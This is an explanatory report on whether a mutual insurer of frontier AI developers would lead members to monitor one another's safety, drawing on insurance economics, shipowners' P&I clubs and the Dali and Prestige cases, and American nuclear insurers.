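# Mutual Insurance and Peer Monitoring Among Frontier AI Developers

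## How a mutual insurer works and why its members might watch one another

A mutual insurer is an insurance company owned by its customers. They pay into a common fund that covers their accidents, and at the end of each year they keep any surplus or make up any shortfall. Shipowners, nuclear plant operators, doctors and law firms have all run such insurers. Several writers have proposed something similar for frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because ordinary insurers offer them little cover against a catastrophe. Developers that pay for one another's accidents might also hold one another to safety standards. Economists have given a reason to expect this and a reason to doubt it, and much depends on how well the members can see what the others are doing.

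### Owners and customers

In a stock insurer, outside investors provide the capital and take the profits and losses, while customers pay a fixed premium and owe nothing further. In a mutual, the customers are also the investors. Laux and Muermann explain in *Mutual versus stock insurers* that a stock insurer needs capital up front before it can sell cover at a fair premium, which is roughly one that matches the losses it expects to pay. A mutual does not, because its policyholders already back it. Anyone who buys a policy also provides capital, so no policyholder can leave that to others.

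Some early English mutuals had no capital. Pearson and Doe (2015), in *Organizational Choice in UK Marine Insurance*, describe the "hull clubs" that owners of coal ships and fishing boats set up in the late eighteenth century. About twenty clubs existed around 1800, with 80 to 100 members on average, all owners or part-owners of ships. The members usually elected a committee each year, took out twelve-month policies on the hull alone, and settled the balance at the annual meeting. Some clubs' rules required them to dissolve if membership fell below twenty, a number that a pool of frontier AI developers could not reach.

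A call is a payment that a mutual demands from its members, including the extra payment after a bad year, which some insurers call a retrospective premium. Economists describe policies with this feature as participating. *Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle* (Picard, 2009) defines them as policies whose holders may receive a dividend or a supplementary bill.

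A captive is an insurer that exists to cover its own parent. A pure captive has one owner and insures only that company, so the cost of an accident stays within the corporate family and no other firm has a reason to ask how the accident happened. A group captive has several owners and insures them all, which makes it one legal form a mutual can take. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a law requiring AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance and would not let a pure captive satisfy it.

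### One loss, followed through

Suppose that ten companies own a mutual and one of them causes an accident that costs other people $900 million. (The figures are invented.) The company pays the first $50 million itself. This is its retention, the part of a loss that a member or an insurer bears before anyone else shares it. The mutual pays the next $250 million. It has also bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers against their own large losses, and the reinsurers pay another $500 million. The policy has then reached its limit, the most it will pay for one event, which here is $750 million on top of the retention. The company must pay the last $100 million itself, and if it cannot, the victims are not compensated for that part of their losses.

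The mutual itself owes $250 million. If premiums brought in $150 million that year, the fund is $100 million short, and the mutual makes a call of $10 million on each of its ten members. Each of the nine companies that had no accident also loses the $15 million that would have been its share of the $150 million surplus in a year without claims, so it is $25 million worse off in all. The reinsurers may well charge everybody more next year.

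### How insurance changes behaviour

Moral hazard is the drop in care that follows when someone else will pay for a loss, as when a fully insured shipowner puts off repairing a leaking hull. Insurers also face adverse selection, the tendency of riskier parties to seek cover while safer ones stay out. Moral hazard arises after the contract is signed, while adverse selection arises beforehand because applicants know something about their own risk that the insurer does not.

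London's marine insurance market in the eighteenth century supplies an example of adverse selection. Two large chartered corporations competed there with private underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house, who were often merchants themselves and knew the ships and captains. On the account that Pearson and Doe find broadly persuasive, the private underwriters could recognise a good ship and charge it less. That left the corporations with poorer risks, which forced up their rates, which drove away more of the good ships. By the end of the century the corporations' premiums were 20 to 30 percent higher than those at Lloyd's. (The historian Adrian Leonard puts more weight on the corporations' caution and high prices than on any lack of information.)

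Calls give a mutual some protection here. In Picard's model, a rival insurer struggles to lure away only the low-risk customers when the existing policies are participating. Roughly, once the low-risk customers leave, the high-risk ones face larger bills from the remaining pool, so they move to the rival too, and the rival no longer has only low-risk customers.

A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages a court might award. The part it could not pay does not deter it. A firm with $5 billion in assets would lose no more from a $50 billion judgment than from a $5 billion one. Trout explains that insurance can help by turning the expected loss into annual premiums, which the firm must pay before any harm occurs. This works only if the premium depends on how careful the firm is. A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance, so he thinks the law would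 have to require it.

Experience rating means setting a member's premium partly by its own record of losses or inspections, as when a driver pays more after a crash. Careless members therefore pay some of the cost of their own carelessness.

### The argument that members will police one another

Peer monitoring is the observation and disciplining of members by other members, or by a body they jointly own. One reason to expect it is that the nine companies that lost the $25 million through another company's accident would each have gained by preventing it. Investors in a stock insurer have a similar stake, but they know less. Companies in the same trade run the same sort of equipment and hire from the same pool of staff, so they can tell a working safety procedure from one that is written down but not followed. Through the insurer they own, they can also act on what they learn by raising the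 offender's premium, demanding changes, or refusing to renew its cover. Where the law or customers require insurance, a refusal may put a company out of business.

Henry Hansmann's 1985 article *The Organization of Insurance Companies*, on which Trout relies, supports the claims that an insurer owned by its policyholders has less reason to act against their interests, and that it can price their risks more accurately and catch more fraud when they know one another's business. Smith and Stutzer (1995), in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, make the theoretical and historical argument that mutuals arose as an efficient response to moral hazard and to aggregate uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how bad a year will be for everybody at once. They give more weight to what the insurer does not know about its customers than to conflicts between owners, managers and customers.

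The mutual form may also suit new risks. *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives* describes Göran Skogh's 1999 theory of how people share losses that nobody can predict. A stock insurer needs some estimate of the odds to set a price, but companies that believe they are in roughly the same position can agree to split any losses without that estimate.

All this depends heavily on how much members know about one another's care. In the model in *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1991), people buy insurance on the market, and then family and friends promise, out of the insurer's sight, to help each other with whatever the policy leaves uncovered. An insurer facing moral hazard deliberately leaves part of the loss with customers to keep them careful. If the friends know no more about one another's care than the insurer does, their help undermines that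 incentive, displaces market insurance and leaves people worse off. The same help is beneficial if they can observe each other's effort perfectly. Real companies fall somewhere between these cases, and the model gives no reason to assume that companies in the same industry can observe one another close to perfectly.

### The argument that they will leave it to others

Sharing a loss also weakens each member's reason to take care, since the others now pay for most of it. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the general problem of a team that produces something together and divides the proceeds. Each member would have to receive the full benefit of its own extra work to put in the right amount of effort, but this is impossible when the members divide everything among themselves. With ten equal partners, for example, each gets only a tenth of what its extra work produces. Rasmusen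 (1987) states the theorem that no contract that allocates all of the output to the members can induce all of them to choose the efficient effort.

Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who can run a scheme in which the team's budget does not balance, for example by keeping money from the whole team when results are poor. This is awkward for a mutual because, almost by definition, its members receive any surplus and cover any shortfall. The outsider would have to be someone such as a reinsurer that raises its price or a government that levies a fine.

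Rasmusen qualifies the theorem for teams whose members dislike risk. A severe enough penalty can motivate them even when a small share of the proceeds cannot. He takes his epigraph from Mark Twain, who thought French railways had few accidents because somebody had to hang for each one. It is unclear whether rival companies would agree to such penalties.

The theorem also assumes that nobody can tell who did what. In Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, only the team's total output is visible, so pay can depend on nothing else. Taken literally, this assumption is too pessimistic for insurance, because everyone in a hull club knew whose ship had sunk, and a mutual can use retentions and experience rating to put part of the cost back on that owner. But the problem remains for rare disasters. If a serious accident happens once in thirty years, a careful member and a reckless one may have identical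 claims records for most of that time, so the mutual has to inspect members to judge how careful they are.

A member that inspects another supplies all the engineers' time but, in a pool of ten, gets only about a tenth of the benefit, so it would rather someone else did the work. It may also be lenient with a company that will inspect it next year. Members can avoid the first problem by jointly paying a permanent staff to inspect everyone, but then they have to agree on how much power to give that staff over them.

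Close ties do not guarantee restraint either. The German miners who insured themselves against accident, illness and old age through the Knappschaften were close to ideal members for a mutual, because they saw themselves as a privileged group with their own ideas of honour and self-help. *Moral Hazard in a Mutual Health Insurance System* examines how sick pay nonetheless raised absence from work among members of these funds between 1867 and 1914. These were individual workers making small, frequent claims, so the case transfers poorly to large companies and rare disasters. However, it does count against the idea that solidarity alone will keep members honest.

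### When insurance lowers harm overall

Trout brings these opposing forces into one model. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm in the AI insurance business, though he states that it did not fund the research.) The model starts from an ideal world in which courts work perfectly and every firm spends on precautions until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. Real firms take less care than this, whether because they are judgment-proof, racing competitors, overconfident, or expecting a government bailout. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, and the reduction grows with the policy's coverage. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses counteract this. They include inspecting customers, pricing each one by its risk, refusing cover, paying for safety research, and even lobbying for stricter rules.

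Insurance reduces harm if the insurer's loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard its policies create, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect, and increases harm if it does not. Insurance can therefore help only where firms were taking too little care and the insurer has stronger reasons than they do to correct this. Trout expects the largest gains for catastrophes that strike third parties, because bystanders, unlike customers, cannot punish a dangerous product by refusing to buy it. The studies of pollution insurance he cites fit this pattern. Insurance appears to reduce harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but for small, frequent pollution it seems to help weakly at best and sometimes to make things worse. Trout does not estimate the size of the opposing effects, so his model can be used to sort cases but not to predict how a new one will turn out.

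Trout claims that nearly all of the most prominent success stories of insurers acting as quasi-regulators involve mutuals. The supporting footnote lists seven works, including studies of lawyers' malpractice cover, the insurers of American police forces, and large US law firms. These cases are not a representative sample, because scholars are more likely to write about an insurer that polices its customers than one that merely pays claims. The trades that form mutuals may also have been careful already. *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives* quotes the view that some mutuals begin when a profession thinks itself low-risk and does not want to share a pool with everybody else. If so, the members' safety is at least as much a reason they formed a mutual as a result of belonging to one.

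Trout's own counter-example makes it even harder to attribute good policing to mutual ownership. American Nuclear Insurers is a stock insurer, yet it keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, inspects power plants regularly, and adjusts each plant's premium by an engineering score from the inspections. It covers only nuclear risks and has a monopoly on certain cover that the law requires. Perhaps an insurer polices well, whoever owns it, when it specialises in a few large customers who cannot go elsewhere. A mutual of AI developers would probably have those features too, which is encouraging, but they would come from the structure of the market rather than from members watching one another.

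A liability insurer pays when a court holds its customer responsible, so it can save money by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove, for example by having records of negligence destroyed, which protects nobody. Trout regards this as the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. He also describes a subtler problem, which arises where victims must prove negligence and courts judge a company largely against ordinary practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry then has good reason to bring laggards up to the usual standard but much less reason to raise it, because a higher standard would expose all its customers to more claims. He thinks other pressures may outweigh this one in practice. But AI developers in a mutual would be both the customers and the insurer, so a low standard would save them money on both precautions and claims.

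Whether a mutual makes its members safer therefore depends on four questions. How much does a member stand to lose from another's carelessness, after accounting for retentions, limits and reinsurance? What can members see of one another's conduct before an accident? What can they do to a member that falls short, and would they do it? And what are regulators, courts, journalists, researchers and the public allowed to know? The last question matters because members with a large stake, good information and credible sanctions could still use their shared knowledge mainly to defend one another.

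## Shipowners' protection and indemnity clubs

Since 1855 shipowners have used mutuals known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs to insure one another against claims by injured people, cargo owners and harbour authorities. Twelve clubs now insure most of the world's ocean-going ships and share the largest claims among themselves. Some proposals for AI developers are modelled on this arrangement. The clubs have shown that commercial rivals can pay for one another's disasters for more than a century, but there is much less evidence that the rivals have also made one another safer.

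### Why owners formed clubs

The hull clubs of around 1800 paid for damage to a member's own ship. Over the next few decades, owners faced growing bills for harm to other people and their property. An English court ruled in 1836 that an ordinary hull policy did not cover damage the insured ship caused to another vessel in a collision. Underwriters then began to cover three-quarters of that liability and left the rest with the owner to encourage careful navigation. The Fatal Accidents Act of 1846 let families sue whoever had negligently killed a relative, at a time when a single emigrant ship might carry hundreds of passengers.

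In 1855 a group of owners founded the Shipowners' Mutual Protection Society in London to cover what underwriters did not, mainly deaths, injuries and the last quarter of collision damage. This cover was the "protection" in the name, and "indemnity" followed in the 1870s, after owners found they could also be liable for cargo lost through bad navigation. Pearson and Doe note that P&I clubs evolved from the older shipowners' associations, so the idea of a mutual was already familiar.

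Insuring the last quarter was not obviously good for safety. Arnott and Stiglitz's model of friends who top up one another's insurance suggests that the effect depends on how well the members could observe one another's care. Owners who sailed from the same few ports could probably observe a good deal. This is less clear for a modern club, whose members may be based on different continents.

### How a club works today

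The European Commission described the clubs in its *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999*, which examined whether their agreements broke competition law. Each club is a non-profit association whose board represents the shipowners and appoints professional managers to run the business. At the time, most of these managers were independent, for-profit companies. Hired specialists therefore do most of the monitoring, and a member who never sits on the board may know little about the other ships in the club.

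This is changing at one large club. In October 2026 members of the UK P&I Club and the TT Club, which insures containers and ports, voted to merge. The two clubs are also buying Thomas Miller, the company that manages them.

An owner pays an advance call for each ship at the start of the policy year, which begins on 20 February. When the Commission wrote, the club usually asked for any supplementary call about three years later, once it knew that year's claims, running costs and investment income. An owner who leaves still owes a share of the claims from its years as a member, even if their size is not yet known. The owner can provide a bank guarantee or pay a release call, which is a lump sum set by the club. The Commission accepted that clubs needed this rule to stop departing members from escaping their debts, but warned that a high release call could deter owners from switching.

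Clubs can also return premium to members instead of calling for more. *Though Balance Sheets are Strong, P&I Clubs Face Risk From Major Casualties* (The Maritime Executive) reports that Gard, the largest club, with more than a quarter of the market, earns enough on its investments to do so.

To insure a ship with a club, an owner normally has to keep it certified by a classification society, which sets technical standards for hulls and machinery and inspects ships against them. Clubs also send their own surveyors, especially to older ships, and can make repairs a condition of cover. The Commission noted that clubs consider factors such as a ship's safety measures and its crew's training when setting rates. This is a form of experience rating, although the Commission thought these judgments were subjective enough for a club to manipulate.

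Clubs can change their members' contracts across most of the world fleet by adding a condition to everyone's cover at once. *Rights of recourse* (Walton, 2025) describes one such condition, which took effect in February 2026. Under widely used shipping rules, an owner who suffers a loss from dangerous cargo can often recover the money from whoever shipped it. A member that signs away this right can no longer automatically claim the resulting liability from its club, and must ask the board to pay at its discretion. The condition directly protects the clubs' money, but it improves safety only to the extent that shippers who expect to pay pack and declare their cargo more carefully.

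### The International Group and the Baltimore bridge

Six British clubs first agreed to share large claims in 1899. In 1999 their successor, the International Group of P&I Clubs, had 19 clubs and covered about 89 percent of world tonnage. It now has 12 clubs and covers more than 85 percent of ocean-going tonnage, according to *Chinese P&I insurer bids to become International Group's 13th club* (PortNews, 2026).

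The Group's largest claim came from the container ship *Dali*, which lost power and struck Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Britannia P&I Club, the successor to the society of 1855, insured the ship. Rosanes, in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, puts the amount set aside at more than $2.8 billion.

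Britannia pays the first $10 million of the claim, and all the clubs share the next $90 million. Reinsurance that the clubs buy together covers the part above $100 million, up to a limit. Anything beyond that limit is the "overspill", which the clubs have agreed to share among all their members. They have bought a further $1 billion of reinsurance against the overspill, so members would pay an overspill call only after that reinsurance ran out.

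The clubs raised the ceiling of the main reinsurance for the policy year that began in February 2026. The table takes a claim of exactly $2.8 billion and applies first the terms in force at the time of the collision, then the current terms. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) sets out the current terms.

| Who pays | On the *Dali*'s terms (2024/25) | On current terms (2026/27) |
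|---|---|---|
| The ship's own club | $10 million | $10 million |
| All the clubs, through the pool | $90 million | $90 million |
| Main joint reinsurance | $2,000 million | $2,250 million |
| Overspill reinsurance | $700 million | $450 million |
| *Overspill reinsurance left over* | *$300 million* | *$550 million* |

The clubs bear slightly more of a large claim than the table shows. They jointly own Hydra, a captive insurer in Bermuda. According to the International Group of P&I Clubs, Hydra holds each club's money in a separate compartment. It reinsures most of the pool layer, and on current terms it also pays the first $103.6 million of a year's claims on the lowest part of the main reinsurance. The clubs would therefore pay roughly $200 million of a $2.8 billion claim, or about 7 percent, and outside reinsurers would pay the rest.

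One of those reinsurers at first declined to pay $180 million of the overspill cover, Rosanes reports, and the clubs put up the money until it agreed. The clubs have not yet made an overspill call on shipowners. But the claim may still grow, and if it passed $3.1 billion, the clubs would have to share the excess for the first time in the Group's history.

Most of the money is for the bridge. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its operator, Synergy Marine, initially tried to use an 1851 American law to cap their total liability at about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the ship after the collision. In May 2026 they settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General said in *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) that the state had examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded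 that it could not recover more from them.

The companies also agreed to pay the federal government $101.98 million for its response costs, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. A third settlement, with the bridge's insurer, was for $350 million, according to DredgeWire's *Insurer secures $350m settlement with Dali owner over Baltimore Key Bridge collapse*. The three settlements total about $2.7 billion, excluding settlements with the families of the dead workers, for which the parties did not disclose the sums.

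The final cost could still rise or fall because the litigation continues. A judge postponed the civil trial in June 2026 and has since dismissed most of the remaining claims, which were mainly for economic losses. Synergy faces a criminal trial in October 2027. The owner and operator are also trying to revive a lawsuit against the shipbuilder, and their settlement with Maryland could return some of the money to them, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026).

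### What one owner's accident costs the others

The *Dali* affects other shipowners mainly through the price of reinsurance. Owners pay towards the joint programme at a rate per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size, and the rate depends on the type of ship. For 2026/27, Gard lists a 15 percent rise for container ships, to $1.0237 per ton, and falls of 8 percent for ordinary oil tankers and 5 percent for dry cargo ships. The owner of a container ship of 100,000 gross tons pays about $102,000 a year, about $13,000 more than the year before. All owners of container ships that size pay the same amount, however careful they have been.

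Thirteen thousand dollars a year is a real cost, but it would not pay for much inspection of other people's ships, and it gives an owner little reason to fall out with a fellow member over maintenance. Investment income weakens the incentive further. In the 2025–26 financial year the twelve clubs together lost $248.5 million on underwriting, meaning that premiums did not cover claims and expenses, but they earned $1.13 billion on their investments, and their free reserves rose to $6.8 billion. The reserves ultimately belong to the members, so members do lose when a claim reduces them, but they notice that loss much less than a bill.

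In 1999 the clubs capped what a member could be billed in an overspill call. The cap for each ship was 2.5 percent of the maximum liability that an international convention set for a ship of that size. The Commission estimated that even a claim reaching the top of the Group's cover would add less than a tenth to most ships' yearly operating costs. The cap is sensible if the aim is to keep careful owners in business after another owner's catastrophe, but it also means that a member's exposure stops growing when an accident becomes most serious for the public.

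Club members have good reason to want careful ships, but the attempt to limit liability in the *Dali* case shows that they have at least as much reason to want low legal limits. If the $43.7 million cap had held, the claim would have stayed within the clubs' pool, with Britannia paying $10 million and the clubs together paying about $34 million. Most of the loss would have stayed with Maryland, federal taxpayers and the bridge's insurer. The cap would have saved the clubs' reinsurers more than any amount of ship inspection after March 2024 could have.

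### Whether the clubs police their members

In *Mutuality in P&I Insurance*, Muntzing (2009) asks why P&I clubs are mutual when commercial insurers could sell the same cover. His thesis gives a mixed assessment of the clubs. He argues that mutual ownership is crucial to loss prevention because it makes loss-prevention schemes legitimate. (A shipowner is presumably more willing to let a surveyor aboard when the surveyor works for a club of shipowners.) He also credits the clubs with spreading information informally and with having the institutional form needed for self-regulation.

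He finds no particular advantage, though, in using a mutual to choose members, since it needs more information than a stock insurer because each member is both insured and insurer. He warns that members may overuse the common fund. He also thinks mutuality makes it harder to keep premiums high enough for liabilities that take years to emerge, though he thinks the clubs may be unusually able to correct this. He explains the mutual form more by uncertainty that affects every owner at once, such as a change in the legal limits on liability. He rejects the idea that owners formed mutuals because they lacked data, which counts against applying Skogh's theory of unpredictable risks to shipping. These arguments are about institutions, however, and don't show how many accidents the clubs have prevented.

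The *Dali* disaster helps show what a club could have detected. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the blackout to a single loose signal wire, judged the disaster entirely preventable, and also found the shipbuilder at fault. A surveyor on a routine visit could easily miss one wire. According to *Judge postpones civil trial over deadly collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the indictment alleges that the ship's operator, Synergy, knowingly used an unsuitable fuel pump and later gave investigators a false account of it. Synergy denies this. An engineer who knew the ship could have noticed a pump in the wrong role. But a company willing to deceive federal investigators would be unlikely to be frank with its insurer, and a club has no power to bring criminal charges.

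The clubs also have some reason to watch each other, since each pays for claims that the others' members cause. In 1999 a club's share of the smaller pooled claims depended equally on its past claims, its tonnage and its total calls. Suppose a club had 10 percent of the Group's tonnage and calls but, because its members were careless, 16 percent of the claims. Under the basic formula, it would pay 12 percent of the shared losses, so the other clubs would carry most of the extra cost. Two adjustments increased the pressure on such a club. One took account of whether a club had been drawing more from the pool than it paid in, and the other charged the club responsible for a claim a 20 percent penalty on the part between $20 million and $30 million.

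Three-quarters of the clubs could also shut a club out of the pool if they did not approve its insurance rules or accounting practices. This was a serious sanction because no club could offer the same cover alone, but it concerned the terms of the policies, not the condition of the ships. The agreements that the Commission described also severely penalized a club for taking on a ship too cheaply, by denying it the other clubs' reinsurance for that ship for two years, but the Commission recorded no equivalent penalty for taking on an unsafe ship.

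Clubs can refuse a bad ship, but it may find cover elsewhere. Around a tenth of world tonnage was outside the Group in 1999, either insured by small independent mutuals or commercial insurers or without any liability insurance. Today there is also a "shadow fleet" of ships that carry sanctioned cargo and often have doubtful insurance. A refusal therefore protects the other members but does not necessarily stop the ship from sailing. Clubs are also under pressure to accept ships. *P&I clubs lost $250m on underwriting last year*, in Insurance Day, describes competition for new tonnage as at an all-time high.

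Substandard ships have sometimes been insured. In 2004 the OECD published a study of how to remove insurance from such ships, which would have had little purpose if insurers already refused them all. The tanker *Prestige*, which broke up off Spain in 2002, was 26 years old and had a single hull, yet it had a valid certificate from a classification society and cover from a club in the International Group. This one case doesn't show how often old tankers obtained both.

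The general improvement in safety since then is hard to credit to the clubs. They already insured nearly nine-tenths of world tonnage in 1999 and insure slightly less now, so wider membership cannot explain it. Other things did change. Governments in many regions coordinated their inspections of foreign ships in port, where officials can detain dangerous vessels. An international code, compulsory from 1998, required shipping companies to run a formal safety management system. The United States and later other countries required tankers to have double hulls, and oil companies began inspecting tankers before hiring them.

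The clubs' reinsurance rates offer some evidence about which of these mattered. By the late 1990s, tankers had produced about 80 percent of the claims large enough to reach the joint reinsurance, so they paid much higher rates than other ships. In 2026/27 ordinary oil tankers pay almost exactly the same rate per ton as dry cargo ships, and container ships pay far more than either. All these ships belong to the same clubs, so if monitoring by fellow owners were the main cause of the tankers' improvement, it would probably have helped the other types about as much. Double hulls and inspections by oil companies, however, applied only to tankers.

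This is weak evidence, since the rates depend on the cost of claims and not on the number of accidents, and container ships have grown much larger. The clubs may also have inspected tankers more strictly than other ships. A proper test would compare ships of the same age, type and flag inside and outside the Group, and follow what happened to ships after a club refused them. It would also have to account for the clubs' choice of members, since a better record inside the Group might reflect good selection. Selection has some value, because an owner who wants cheap and ample cover has to stay acceptable to a club, but it achieves less than getting careless owners to take more care.

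### The limits on price competition

Because the clubs in the International Group share claims, if one club charged a careless owner too little, all the others would help pay when that owner had an accident. The Group therefore restricted what a club could quote for a ship that another club already insured. For the first year, the new club could not quote less than the existing club's rate unless an expert committee found that rate unreasonably high.

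Greek shipowners complained to the European Commission in 1983, and the Commission objected to several of the rules. In 1985 it granted a ten-year exemption from competition law after the clubs agreed to changes. One change let a club offer a lower rate if it reached a binding agreement with the owner by 30 September, almost five months before the new policy year. Owners or clubs made 145 requests in the eight years between 1986 and 1994 for which the Commission had figures, and only one led to a transfer. In September, clubs could not yet know what reinsurance would cost, and a club that quoted too low faced the two-year penalty.

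The clubs asked to renew the exemption in 1995, and the Greek Shipping Cooperation Committee, which represented Greek owners in London, complained again. This time the dispute was also about the amount of cover. All the clubs offered the same limit, around $18 billion, and the Commission found that many owners wanted less. It called offering only this limit an abuse of the clubs' dominant position. The clubs cut the common minimum to about $4.25 billion and made clear that each was free to offer more or less outside the pool.

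Competition law thus reduced the money that the pool promised to victims by more than three-quarters. No claim had ever come near the old limit of $18 billion, and the Commission had heard warnings that a call on that scale could bankrupt much of the industry, so the pool may not have been able to pay the full amount. The *Dali* claim would have fitted under the new limit. The complaint came from customers who wanted less cover at a lower price, and nobody in the dispute represented potential victims, such as people who live under bridges or beside fishing grounds. The European Parliament came closest, urging the Commission in a 1996 resolution to respect the principle that polluters should pay.

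The clubs defended their common rules by arguing that pooling on this scale cannot work without them. A club will not share claims with a rival that sells the same shared cover for less, because its own members would leave for the rival while the club kept paying part of the rival's claims. It also will not pay for risks it never agreed to cover, so the clubs have to approve one another's policy terms. The Commission accepted both points in 1999.

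It also accepted that there was room for only one pool. It had asked leading London brokers and the Group's main reinsurers how much reinsurance clubs of different sizes could obtain. They answered that a club with 30 percent of world tonnage could obtain enough for $1.5 billion of cover and one with 45 percent enough for $2 billion, but that anything above $3 billion required more than half. The largest club had 16 percent. On these figures, no club could have supplied the highest levels of cover alone, so the clubs were not suppressing competition at those levels.

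This evidence warrants caution because the reinsurers who answered already sold to the Group, and the figures described the market at one moment. Cover for a loss the size of the *Dali*'s would have counted as the highest level then, but a larger reinsurance market might support two pools now. The Commission also promised to revoke the exemption if the Group's market share exceeded twice the minimum needed. It had put that minimum at more than half the world's tonnage, so the threshold was above 100% and the Group could never have reached it. *The International Group of P&I Clubs*, a Swedish legal analysis of the decision, found several points in the Commission's reasoning unclear or deficient.

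The clubs' defence also does not justify the full scope of their price rules, which applied to the whole cost of claims, including the $5 million that each club then paid alone. Those smaller claims made up 82 percent of the clubs' claims by value. The Commission said that clubs could share large claims without agreeing on the price of small ones. It still exempted the agreement on small claims until February 2009, because it thought that clubs could easily shift costs on paper between the parts of the rate for small and large claims, and that nobody could police this. The clubs did have to exclude administrative costs from the price rules and publish a comparable figure for them.

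After the exemption expired, the Commission opened another investigation in August 2010. By then, European law automatically exempted insurance pools only if their members held no more than 20 or 25 percent of the market, depending on the type of pool (Mondaq, *Commission opens formal investigation into Protection & Indemnity Clubs*). The International Group's share was far higher. Two years later, the European Commission announced in *Antitrust* (2012) that it had closed the case because the answers from shipowners, brokers and commercial insurers were not conclusive enough to confirm its concerns. It left the clubs' rules in place without ruling on whether they were lawful.

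The price rules may have helped with safety in one respect. The first-year rule makes it harder for a careless owner whose club raises their rate to move to a cheaper club the following February. It also makes it harder for a careful owner to leave a club that is inefficient or simply expensive. Regulators would struggle to tell how much of each effect the agreement produces, since in both cases owners stay where they are.

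Newcomers also depend on the Group's consent. In 1999 the Commission made the clubs adopt objective conditions for reinsuring independent insurers, give written reasons when they refused, and allow an appeal to arbitrators. Before that, the Group, the only organisation able to supply the highest levels of cover, could refuse a competitor without giving reasons. China P&I Club, which insures 2,199 ships and already buys reinsurance through the Group, applied for full membership in October 2026. The twelve existing clubs will assess the application against criteria they agreed among themselves.

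### The *Prestige* and the rule of paying first

P&I clubs traditionally promise to reimburse a member for what it has paid to others, a rule lawyers call "pay to be paid". Suppose a company's only ship sinks and a court orders the company to pay $500 million for the pollution. The company cannot pay, so the club owes nothing. The rule can therefore remove cover because a company is judgment-proof, which is the problem insurance is supposed to help with. In 1990 Britain's highest court upheld the rule against victims who had tried to claim from clubs after the shipowners became insolvent.

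The tanker *Prestige* spilled tens of thousands of tonnes of heavy fuel oil on the coasts of Spain and France. An international convention on oil pollution let victims claim directly from the ship's insurer, the London P&I Club, but only up to a limit that was a small fraction of the damage. Spain pursued the club for much more in Spanish courts. The club instead began an arbitration in London, relying on its rules, which required disputes to be arbitrated there and the shipowner to pay claims before the club reimbursed it. In 2013 the arbitrator decided for the club, and the English courts upheld the award.

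Spain's Supreme Court nevertheless held the club liable in 2016, up to the policy's limit of $1 billion, and a Spanish court later ordered it to pay around €855 million. In 2022 the European Union's highest court ruled that the English judgment on the arbitration could not block recognition of the Spanish judgment. The High Court in London still refused to enforce it in 2023, and the litigation continued on appeal.

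The clubs can argue that their members agreed to insure each other, at a price that reflected those terms, and never promised an open-ended fund for the public. They also often pay victims directly, or give guarantees so that a court will release a detained ship. Both points are fair, but they leave payment beyond the legal minimum largely to the clubs' discretion. British law now overrides pay-first clauses in most kinds of liability insurance when the customer is insolvent. In marine insurance, it overrides them only for claims of death or personal injury, so a pay-first clause may still block a coastal town's claim against a club for an oil spill on its beaches.

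## Nuclear operators' mutual insurer and its link to peer inspection

The operators of American nuclear power plants insure one another against damage to their plants, and their mutual insurer requires them to accept inspection by other operators. The inspections began after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Since then American plants have become far more reliable, and none has had a comparable accident. No other industry has tied peer monitoring so closely to a mutual insurer. But the insurance seems to have mattered mainly because it made every operator take part. The fear that one more accident would close all their plants and the regulator's power to close plants itself probably did more to change operators' behavior.

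### Three organisations that are easily confused

| | Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) | American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Plant operators, who own it | Outside insurance companies | Plant operators, who fund it |
| What it insures | Damage to members' own plants | Harm to the public | Nothing |
| Whom it sends to plants | Loss-prevention specialists | Its own nuclear engineers | Teams that include staff from other plants |

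Only NEIL is a mutual. When commercial nuclear power began in the 1950s, insurers in each country formed pools because no single company could bear the cost of a bad accident. The European Commission's *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* explains that these pools cooperated with one another, so plant operators saw little competition among the pools. In 1973 American operators founded a mutual as an alternative. NEIL followed in 1980, at first to pay for the electricity a utility must buy elsewhere while a damaged plant stands idle. By 2010 it had largely taken over the property business of the American insurers' pool. According to the ratings agency AM Best, NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of American nuclear utilities (Captive International, *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating*, 2019).

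NEIL aims to hold enough resources to pay two losses at the policy limit (NEIL, 2025). If it runs short, it can require its members to contribute more, up to a maximum of ten times a year's premium according to utilities' annual reports. In good years it returns money to members as distributions and credits. Aon's *U.S. Power Industry Update* (2018) reports that NEIL's board voted unanimously to improve the discounts for members that accept a higher retention.

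Outside insurers reinsure some of NEIL's property risks through a pool that American Nuclear Insurers runs for its member companies. These companies therefore lose money after a large accident whether it damages the plant or harms its neighbours.

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation reached the public. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The damage to the owner was much greater, since it lost a reactor that had been in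 commercial service for three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

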